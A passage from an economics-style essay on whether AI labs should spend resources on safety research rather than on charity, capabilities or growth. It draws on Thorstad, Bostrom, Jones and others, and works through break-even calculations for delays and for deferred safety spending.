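Let *r* be the risk per century and *v* the value of a century. If safety work removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and doesn't change later risks, the gain is *fv*. This century accounts for *frv* of that gain, so counting the whole future multiplies the benefit by only 1/*r*. The multiplier is 5 if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 100 if it is 1 percent. By comparison, replacing 8 billion people with 10 quadrillion multiplied the benefit by more than a million.

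The larger figures hold only if the risk falls sharply after this century and stays low for a very long time. Some people expect this because, for instance, humanity might settle other planets or well-designed AI might help prevent later disasters. Thorstad finds the arguments for it weak. If he is right, people who think the world is very dangerous have less reason than they suppose to value the far future so highly, because humanity would probably not last long enough to enjoy it.

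Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (2024) also argues that writers on existential risk confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one period, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and assume very large future populations without asking how many children people will choose to have. Correcting these mistakes can lower the estimated value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

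These objections mostly don't apply to the calculation with 8 billion people, because it counts no future generations. But confusing the risk in one period with the total risk can still distort it. Suppose the risk from AI is 0.1 percent a year for thirty years, or about 3 percent in total. A method that makes one year's models safe and then stops working can remove at most 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who compared its cost with the full 3 percent would overstate its value up to thirtyfold. Other dangers matter less, since a 10 percent chance that something else kills everyone first would lower the value of the safety work by only about a tenth.

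Thorstad has also questioned on his blog whether the usual arguments for a high risk from AI justify the probabilities people attach to them. This is the more damaging criticism of the smaller calculation, because the result depends largely on the figure for the initial risk. A lab that uses the calculation should show how the result changes if the risk is a hundred times lower than the lab thinks.

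### Acting on tiny probabilities

Even someone who accepts the arithmetic may hesitate to choose a 1 in 40,000 chance of preventing extinction over saving 200,000 lives with fair certainty. Maximizing expected value seems to lead to absurd choices when probabilities become small enough. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. However little you trust him, he can name a benefit large enough that paying him has the higher expected value.

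One response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a danger that such men ignore. By this rule, a lab could disregard the 1 in 40,000 chance and support the charity. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, under which the 1 in 40,000 chance would still count. The result depends on the threshold, and it is hard to give a principled reason for any particular one.

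Thresholds also give odd results when many people contribute to the same goal. Suppose 400 safety projects would each cut the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. Together they would cut it by one percentage point, which hardly anyone would dismiss. But if each project's funder applied Buffon's rule, none would go ahead.

The two bets differ, however, in how likely they are to save anyone. At GiveWell's prices, about one malaria net in 900 saves a life, so a donor who buys a single net will probably save nobody. A donor who buys 92 million nets will almost certainly save many people, because the successes and failures average out. The safety budget offers no such averaging, and in all likelihood humanity's survival will not depend on whether one lab spent an extra billion dollars.

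Whether this favours the charity depends on what the donor wants to avoid. Donors who dislike spending money that achieves nothing have a reason to buy nets, while those who want above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world have a reason to fund safety, since extinction is much worse than the deaths the nets would prevent. The second attitude seems better for someone spending on behalf of others, because the people at risk care about surviving, not about whether a particular donor deserves the credit.

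In practice, the difficulty of measuring such probabilities is probably a bigger problem than their small size. Engineers regularly act on risks well below 1 in 40,000, but they can estimate those risks from records of past failures, and no such record exists for extinction. If a safety team claims that its research cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a critic says 0.0001, they have no obvious way to settle the disagreement, yet the research is four times as good as the charity on the first figure and one twenty-fifth as good on the second.

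### Whether future risk distracts from present harm

Another objection is that concern about extinction takes attention and resources from people whom AI harms today, for example through biased decisions, false information or loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to direct public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI in their legislative proposals.
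2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

Conclusion: the discussion distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues examine whether the premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether the discussion causes it and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products, so an industry can influence policy without talk of catastrophe.

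Evidence about politicians also goes against the argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues add that interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew while worry about extinction increased. They conclude that the evidence largely does not support the argument, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist.

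This is reasonable evidence that attention to present harms did not collapse, but it can't show how much attention those harms would have received otherwise. The examples are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Thorstad's blog post, which the paper summarises, makes a subtler charge, that companies talk about existential risk to appear responsible and so face less pressure to deal with the harm they already cause. A lab could do this without reducing anyone's interest in AI ethics.

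The objection has more force inside a lab than in public debate. Public interest in one danger may encourage interest in another, but a chip being used for research on future models can't test a present one for bias at the same time. The objection supports giving present harms a larger share of the safety budget, and perhaps increasing the budget overall. It gives no reason to move money from safety to building stronger models or buying malaria nets.

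The same applies to the Argument from Human Frailty, which Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or poor regulation. On this view, we already have other reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes control. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which failings matter may require studying those scenarios. Even if the argument succeeded, it would favour spending on security, staff training and oversight, much of which also belongs in a lab's safety budget.

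### Where money withheld from safety goes

A dollar withheld from safety research at an AI company would normally go to capability research or to serving customers, not to a charity, as the comparison has assumed so far. The evidence for this is indirect, because no lab has published a record of what happened to money it took from safety, but all of it supports this. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, as it spent heavily on computing capacity to train and run models. A company in that position has no surplus to give away. If it saves a million dollars on safety, it will probably buy more compute or raise slightly less from investors.

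If a fraction *q* of the withheld money would reach a charity as good as GiveWell's, taking a billion dollars from safety saves 200,000*q* lives through charity. If *q* is 1 percent, that is 2,000 lives, and safety spending would have to cut extinction risk by only 1 in 4 million to match it, instead of 1 in 40,000. The other $990 million still has some value, and a full comparison would include the benefits and dangers of whatever it buys. But that value can't be estimated from the number of children a billion dollars could save. A manager who cites malaria nets to justify moving chips from safety to a new product is comparing safety with something the company has no plan to fund.

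Cutting safety spending could also benefit charities indirectly, by raising the value of the shares they own in a lab. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received a 26 percent stake when the company restructured in October 2025. According to WFTV, Anthropic plans to dedicate 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their own shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the IPO price. That portion is about 7.5 percent of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation, so the two commitments together cover about an eighth of the company.

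These stakes could raise *q* well above 1 percent. Suppose every dollar OpenAI withheld from safety added a dollar to its value. The Foundation's share would be 26 cents, and if it spent that as well as GiveWell does, a billion dollars withheld would eventually save 52,000 people. To match that, a billion dollars spent on safety would have to cut extinction risk by 0.00065 percentage points.

This figure is optimistic. Less safety work could make the company less valuable, say if a model caused an expensive accident, and money spent on capability research may not earn a return. The owners may also wait many years before giving the money away. Washington Jewish Week's *The Promise of Billions* points out that the pledges by Anthropic's founders are voluntary, revocable and legally unenforceable. A charity that owns part of a lab also doesn't have to spend its money on anything like malaria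 nets, as the OpenAI Foundation's grants show.

### The OpenAI Foundation's choice between health and AI

The OpenAI Foundation can choose between AI safety and other causes, because money that it doesn't grant to one programme is available for another. On paper, its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began that year with about $14 million on hand.

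The OpenAI Foundation's spending has been much smaller. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit business. In 2024 it granted $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two AI safety grants in that total, of $1 million and $950,000, together about a quarter of it. In 2025 the nonprofit granted about $41 million, nearly all of it to community organisations.

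In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and AI resilience, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across those two causes, jobs and community programmes. It appears to have moved quickly since. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

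The Foundation's announcements account for only part of that billion. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the first life sciences grants and the grants being prepared for AI resilience, the programme he leads. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced a second set of science grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists grants to 163 local nonprofits in the United States.

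| Programme | Announced amount |
|---|---|
| Life sciences, first grants (April 2026) | $100 million |
| Life sciences, public health data (September 2026) | more than $125 million |
| AI resilience (in preparation in 2026) | more than $130 million |
| Community organisations (October 2026) | $50 million |

Of this $405 million, about 56 percent was for life sciences and 32 percent for AI resilience. AI resilience covers four areas, which are research on the safety of AI models, defences against engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba gave no figure for model safety, but an equal split would give it about $33 million. The Foundation probably spent several times as much on life sciences as on model safety, though the rest of the billion could change that.

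The health grants also differ from the charities in the outside-use argument, whose cost per life saved is known. The grants support research on Alzheimer's disease and the creation of scientific datasets, such as one meant to help predict how the body absorbs a drug. Mahajan and Trefethen note that 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Such research may do a great deal of good, but nobody knows its cost per life saved, so the Foundation is choosing between two kinds of research with uncertain returns. It could buy malaria nets instead, and at $5,000 a life, the $225 million for life sciences would have saved 45,000 people.

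The Foundation can also affect safety spending without making grants, since it appoints OpenAI's board. If it gives a university $1 million for safety research, it has $1 million less for other causes. If the company spends an extra $1 million on safety and its value falls by $1 million, the Foundation's 26 percent stake loses only $260,000 and the other shareholders bear the rest. So the Foundation would save money by having OpenAI do any work that a lab can do as well as a university. The other shareholders may object, and some work should be independent of the company. Zaremba says independent institutions are needed to evaluate models, even though AI companies already invest heavily in model safety.

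### Grant-makers and employees

Coefficient Giving also faces a real choice, because it funds both global health and work on risks from AI. It committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and later raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. A dollar it moves from AI safety to malaria prevention does reach people at risk of malaria, so *q* is close to 1 and the full comparison applies. But the safety work that would lose funding is mostly at universities and nonprofits. An extra dollar may do more for those groups than for a lab's own safety team if they have less compute, or less if their research requires access to a lab's newest models, so the result of Coefficient Giving's comparison doesn't apply directly to a lab's budget.

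Anthropic's 5,300 employees will soon make the same kind of choice with their own money. WFTV reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Singer told the outlet that the new wealth offered a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. An employee with $1 million to donate can expect to save about 200 people by giving it to a malaria charity, or to cut extinction risk by 1 in 40 million by giving it to a safety nonprofit.

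Anthropic matches some of these donations with company money. Washington Jewish Week puts Anthropic's matching expenses at about $2.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than eight times the rough estimate of $246 million for a year of its safety research compute. This is the clearest case of a lab giving its own money to outside causes on a large scale. If all of it went to charities as good as GiveWell's, it would save about 420,000 people. Safety research would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points to do as well with the same sum. But employees choose many of the recipients, and some may well choose AI safety.

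The cost of saving a life would probably rise if much more of this money arrived at once. WFTV cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, about 37 times what GiveWell expected to grant in 2026. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money well is hard. If charities ran out of good projects before they ran out of donations, each extra dollar moved to them from safety research would save fewer people than GiveWell's current cost estimates suggest.

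## Whether slower AI costs more than the safety it buys

According to the delay argument, moving compute to safety means later cures, slower economic growth and less use of services people already value. The comparison is with uses a lab would really choose, because most of the resources it doesn't give to safety go to capability research or customers.

The largest loss from slowing AI could be medical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) cured disease and reversed ageing, each week without it would mean more than a million preventable deaths.

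Slower growth would affect everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers AI that raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2 percent, the United States average for the past 150 years, to 10 percent. If that acceleration starts six weeks late, people will be about 0.9 percent poorer than they would have been for as long as the fast growth lasts.

Nobody knows whether AI will bring either benefit, or how quickly. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates soon, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. The loss of existing services is smaller but more certain, and is the only one of the three losses that appears in a lab's accounts.

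### What revenue measures

A sale shows that the buyer valued the service at least as much as its price. Suppose customers pay $50 million for a month's use of our block of 10,000 chips, and serving them costs the lab $20 million, not counting the chips. The lab earns $30 million, as in the earlier example. If those customers would have paid up to $90 million, they gain another $40 million, so the month's use is worth $70 million to the lab and its customers together.

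This gap can be large. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes only about $40,000 of goods and services a year. Free users of a chatbot add nothing to revenue, however much it helps them.

Revenue can also overstate the benefit. A company that buys a model to win customers from a competitor may gain mostly at the competitor's expense. And because buyers can only pay what they have, a hedge fund may outbid a rural clinic for compute that would do more good in the clinic.

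The most serious thing revenue leaves out is risk to other people. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion can't lose more than $1.5 trillion, so an extra 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk costs them at most $1.5 billion in expectation. At $10 million per life, a typical American figure that Jones cites, the same risk costs the 340 million people of the United States $3.4 trillion. Revenue is a reasonable guide for choosing between two products with similar risks, but a poor one for choosing between a product and safety research, because most of the value of safety research goes to people who don't pay the lab for it.

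### If future people count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with what looks like an extreme argument for speed and ends with the opposite conclusion.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each, 100 billion trillion people could live there at once.
2. Every century of delay in settling those stars therefore loses about that many lives, or more than 10 trillion per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 100,000 trillion trillion lives per second.
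3. If those lives would be worth living, and a life counts equally whenever it occurs, then even a one-second delay is an enormous loss.
4. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, would lose all of those lives instead of a few seconds' worth.
5. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could cause would last years or decades. A small change in the chance of reaching that future therefore matters far more than the date.

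Conclusion: cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The last figure follows from simple arithmetic. If the good future would last *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of it, and a cut of Δ*p* in the risk saves a fraction Δ*p*. The two are equal when

*d* = Δ*p* × *T*.

If the future lasts a billion years (*T*) and a delay cuts the risk by 1 percentage point (Δ*p*), the longest worthwhile delay (*d*) is 10 million years. A six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 1 in 9 billion.

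Thorstad's objection, that humanity would go on facing other dangers, greatly shortens *T*. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 percent per century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 years, and reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth a century of delay. At 20 percent per century, the same reduction is worth five years. That is still much longer than any delay a safety budget is likely to cause, so people who give future generations equal weight should nearly always prefer safety to speed, provided the safety work does reduce the risk.

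The result changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people. On this view, nobody loses anything by never being born, so the empty galaxies don't matter in themselves. Bostrom considers two possibilities. If nobody alive today will live to see the advanced civilisation, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of us, which is terrible but comparable to other disasters such as world poverty. If some of us might live to enjoy it, perhaps for a very long time, we could lose that chance through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives, so people who hold this view have to weigh one danger against the other.

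### If only people alive today count

Bostrom does that weighing in his 2026 paper. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that everyone dies, then raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if

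(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Neither limit is a reason to cut safety research, because a lab setting its safety budget isn't choosing between building superintelligence now and never building it. Someone who would accept a 20 percent risk of extinction rather than go without superintelligence should still be glad to reduce that risk to 19 percent.

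His next model is more useful because it allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Waiting longer raises life expectancy only while the risk is above

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

With death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, and a risk that falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, this threshold is 18.6 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, it takes about eight months to reach. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations, of which these are some:

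| Yearly fall in risk | 5 percent starting risk | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1 percent | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

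Waits are short when safety work progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and when it progresses very quickly, because the work is soon finished.

These waits are probably too short, however, because the model's death rate is too high. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.76 percent of the population a year, since most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Using the actual rate lowers the threshold from 18.6 to about 6 percent. The wait from a 20 percent starting risk then grows from eight months to about eleven years, though it would be somewhat shorter because the people now alive would be aging. With a starting risk of 5 percent, there would still be no wait.

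In Bostrom's case with a 20 percent starting risk that falls 10 percent a year, the best wait lengthens from 8.1 months to 2.6 years if people discount future years by 3 percent. The wait disappears if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and returns at 1.1 years if people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The best date evidently depends on people's preferences as well as on facts about AI.

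He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI (AI that roughly matches people at most tasks) becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI takes five years to build, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months and at 25 percent a year for another year. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause before release is about nine months. If people could also shorten the first stage freely, they should skip it and pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by about 4.5 years. This is a reason to keep compute available for safety work on a dangerous new model once it exists. But the fast progress after AGI is an assumption, and a safety team that had done little beforehand might not be able to use the compute well.

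In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the position argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the discussion published with the paper, Jan Kulveit objects that people care about things the calculation leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. The paper also states that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It is therefore weak support for cutting a safety budget, especially since some waiting is usually optimal in its models when the risk is high and safety work is making good progress.

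### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones starts from the economic benefits. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. People should go on using it until

*v* = *g* / δ,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American *v* is now about 6 ($250,000 divided by $40,000), and it rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them while staying alive means at least as much.

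If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people would have to become 55 times richer, which would take 40 years and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the threshold *g*/δ is only 5, so they shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

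His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest probability of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year.

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
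| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0 percent | 93.4 percent | 57.2 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29.0 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent | 26.9 percent |

For people with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk from AI, because extra money soon adds little to their well-being. Longer life doesn't lose its value this way, so halving the death rate would justify a much larger risk. The argument against delay therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth, unless well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer.

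Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up AI that could replace all human labour if the risk couldn't be eliminated. If well-being has no upper limit, the planner would no longer give up such AI, but would still pay a lot for safety. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more.

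These models mostly compare using AI with not using it. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he covers safety spending in a later paper. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added both to Jones's model. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it was not in the original.

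Jones's model also assumes that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify accepting less risk.

### The break-even for a six-week delay

A lab can make the comparison directly for a particular delay. Take six weeks, the length of a delay at Anthropic in 2026, and suppose that AI would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would cost 6.9 million lives. Among 8.2 billion people, a cut in extinction risk saves as many lives in expectation if it is

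6.9 million / 8.2 billion = 0.084 percentage points,

or about 1 in 1,200. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1 percent, the safety work done during the delay has to remove a twelfth of it.

This is close to the highest plausible cost in lives, because no one expects a new model to end death on arrival. Other assumptions lower the break-even:

| Assumption | Cost of the delay | Required cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
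|---|---|---|
| AI ends all death | 6.9 million lives | 0.084 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 690,000 lives | 0.0084 |
| A rival's equally good AI arrives two weeks after the lab's planned date | 2.3 million lives | 0.028 |
| Life-years count, with 10 years lost per death in the delay and 40 per death in an extinction | 69 million life-years | 0.021 |

A slow rollout of treatments would not further reduce the total number of deaths caused by the delay. If treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, hardly anyone would die because of the delay in the first year, but the delay would also put off the date when the treatments reached everyone. The total would still be six weeks' worth of the deaths that AI eventually prevents, though most of those deaths would happen later.

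A rival can reduce the benefit of a delay as well as its cost. If the risks from the two systems add up, the lab's safety work lowers the total risk by as much as it lowers the risk from the lab's own system, so cutting the latter by 0.028 percentage points is enough. But if the first system to arrive poses all the risk, waiting beyond the two weeks achieves nothing unless the rival adopts the safety work. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading lab to use up its lead on precautions, because the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the current leader is at most a few months ahead.

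Counting life-years instead of lives strengthens the case for safety only if AI extends life modestly. Most people who die in any six weeks are old, so with ordinary medicine they would lose fewer years by dying than the average person would lose to extinction. If AI let everyone live for 1,400 years, the old would lose as much by dying as the young, and the break-even would return to 0.084 percentage points.

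A delay that doesn't improve safety is a pure loss, as when a finished model waits six weeks for a committee to meet. If the safety work has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, then to justify the delay it has to cut the risk by 0.84 points when it succeeds. A delay might also increase the danger, for instance by letting a less careful lab take the lead.

People's interests also conflict in ways the average hides. An 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying within a year has a 1.2 percent chance of dying in six weeks, so a delay of that length has to cut extinction risk by 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of 0.008 points is enough. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, favours an earlier launch.

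Delayed growth is a further loss from slowing AI. If I put a six-week delay of 10 percent growth into Jones's second model, it is as bad as 0.08 percentage points of extinction risk under logarithmic utility, and 0.02 points with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. Including growth could as much as double the first figure in the table, but the required cut in risk would still be far below one percentage point.

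### Safety spending that causes no delay

The break-even calculation assumes that the delay postpones all the later benefits of AI, but much safety spending doesn't postpone them. If a safety test takes four weeks and the engineers meanwhile need five to prepare the product, the test doesn't delay the release. Using idle chips for safety work or funding outside researchers needn't slow the lab either.

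Researchers can keep working on the next model while a lab holds back a finished one. If the delay lasts six weeks, the public loses six weeks of the new model's improvement over the old one, which is much less than six weeks of all the benefits AI will eventually bring. Pausing training for six weeks is closer to the case in the calculation.

The effect of safety spending also depends on where the compute comes from. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers doesn't delay any future capabilities, but customers lose services in the meantime. Taking it from capability research delays better models and their benefits to customers. It also exposes people for longer to the dangers of each model along the way, which offsets part of the safety gained.

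Even if a lab takes all the added safety compute from capability research, the delay may be modest. Under Gan's square-root rule, doubling safety's share of compute from 6 to 12 percent slows progress by about 3 percent, which adds about two and a half weeks to an 18-month development period if the lab's total compute stays constant. If AI would end all death and no rival would arrive sooner, the extra research would have to cut extinction risk by 0.037 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700, to justify that delay.

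Safety work can bring a release forward. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who can't test the system do best to wait 6.3 years before launching it. With tests, they launch after 4.2 years on average, because good results justify going ahead sooner. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but people are better off overall because the tests also show when to wait longer.

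## Whether revenue and a lead now pay for more safety later

Under the reinvestment argument, safety research is worth paying for, and the only question is when. A lab that grows first may later have more money, better models and more influence, which would let it do more for safety than it can today.

### The case for growing first

Each part of the case is plausible. A frontier lab without revenue has to fund safety research with money from investors, who may not care about safety. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so a team that studies weaker ones could miss it. Governments and rival labs are more likely to listen to a company that builds leading models than to one that has fallen behind.

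Anthropic makes this case about itself. In a statement quoted in Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), the company calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to others. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the bet is supposed to work because a place at the frontier helps Anthropic hire the best alignment researchers, publish its practices and gain credibility with policymakers, and because rivals will copy the practices they see working.

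It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. But Dubach thinks the companies may have developed these in parallel under similar regulatory pressure, and that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and the heads of several other AI companies soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out. Frazier cautions that Amodei's large financial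 stake in Anthropic may affect his analysis of policy.

Even if all of this is right, it mainly shows that a lab concerned with safety should have revenue and strong models, not that its next block of chips should go to customers instead of safety research. Anthropic's revenue is many times the cost of its safety research compute, so it doesn't need to cut that research to survive. The argument for cutting it has to be that investing the savings elsewhere would do more for safety later.

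### A test for deferring safety spending

Suppose a lab has one unit of resources that would do *v*₀ worth of good as safety research now. If the lab uses the unit to grow instead, it will have 1 + *g* units later. With probability *q* it keeps its promise to spend them on safety, where each does *v*₁ worth of good, and otherwise safety gets nothing. Deferring the unit does more for safety only if

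*q*(1 + *g*)*v*₁ > *v*₀.

In the earlier example, a block of 10,000 chips earned $30 million from customers in a month. At the ordinary rental price of $14.4 million per block, that would pay for slightly more than two blocks of safety research later, so *g* is about 1. If *q* is one half, the doubling and the risk of a broken promise cancel out, and the choice depends only on whether a unit of safety work is worth more later than now.

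| Situation, with resources doubling | *v*₁ as a multiple of *v*₀ | Value of deferring if *q* is one half (spending now = 1) | *q* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work is equally useful later | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Better models make it half again as useful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 33 percent |
| 40 percent of the risk has already passed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 83 percent |
| Both of the above | 0.9 | 0.9 | 56 percent |
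| 60 percent of the risk has already passed | 0.4 | 0.4 | impossible |

Later research can't prevent a disaster that has already happened, so the case for waiting depends on when the risk falls. Gan uses a scenario in which AI develops in 18 months from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with three quarters of the risk in the last three months. Safety work deferred until then could still address that three quarters, which favours waiting. But the lab would have only three months to do the research, and Gan notes in his paper on compute allocation that safety knowledge acquired early protects more of the period that follows. A lab also can't count on having many years to grow. Anthropic, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, considers it possible that AI will begin to transform the world within a decade.

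*g* depends on the extra growth from the deferred unit and on the price of chips when the lab wants them back. Dubach reports that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold each year for three years, but using that figure would overestimate *g*, because nearly all of the growth would have happened without the few percent of compute that safety research uses. If an identical block later costs $25 million, the $30 million buys only 1.2 blocks, and *q* has to be at least 83 percent even if safety work is as useful as before.

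Deferring a whole year's safety budget is worse than deferring a little of it. Suppose the value of a year's safety work equals the square root of spending. Spending one unit in each of two years is then worth 2. If the lab skips the first year, doubles the unit it saved and spends three units in the second year, the work is worth only 1.73, even though the lab has fully kept its promise. If it defers only a tenth of the first year's budget, the two years' work is worth 2.04 if the promise is certain to be kept, and just under 2 if *q* is one half.

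The argument also needs a point at which deferring stops. If *g*, *q* and the value of safety work stay the same, the test will favor deferring every year. A promise with an 80 percent chance of lasting each year has only a 51 percent chance of lasting three. A lab that makes this argument should therefore name the date or capability level at which it will start spending, and say who can hold it to that. OpenAI reportedly turned down compute requests from a safety team to which it had promised a fifth of its compute, so *q* is below 1.

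### How another competitor affects the race

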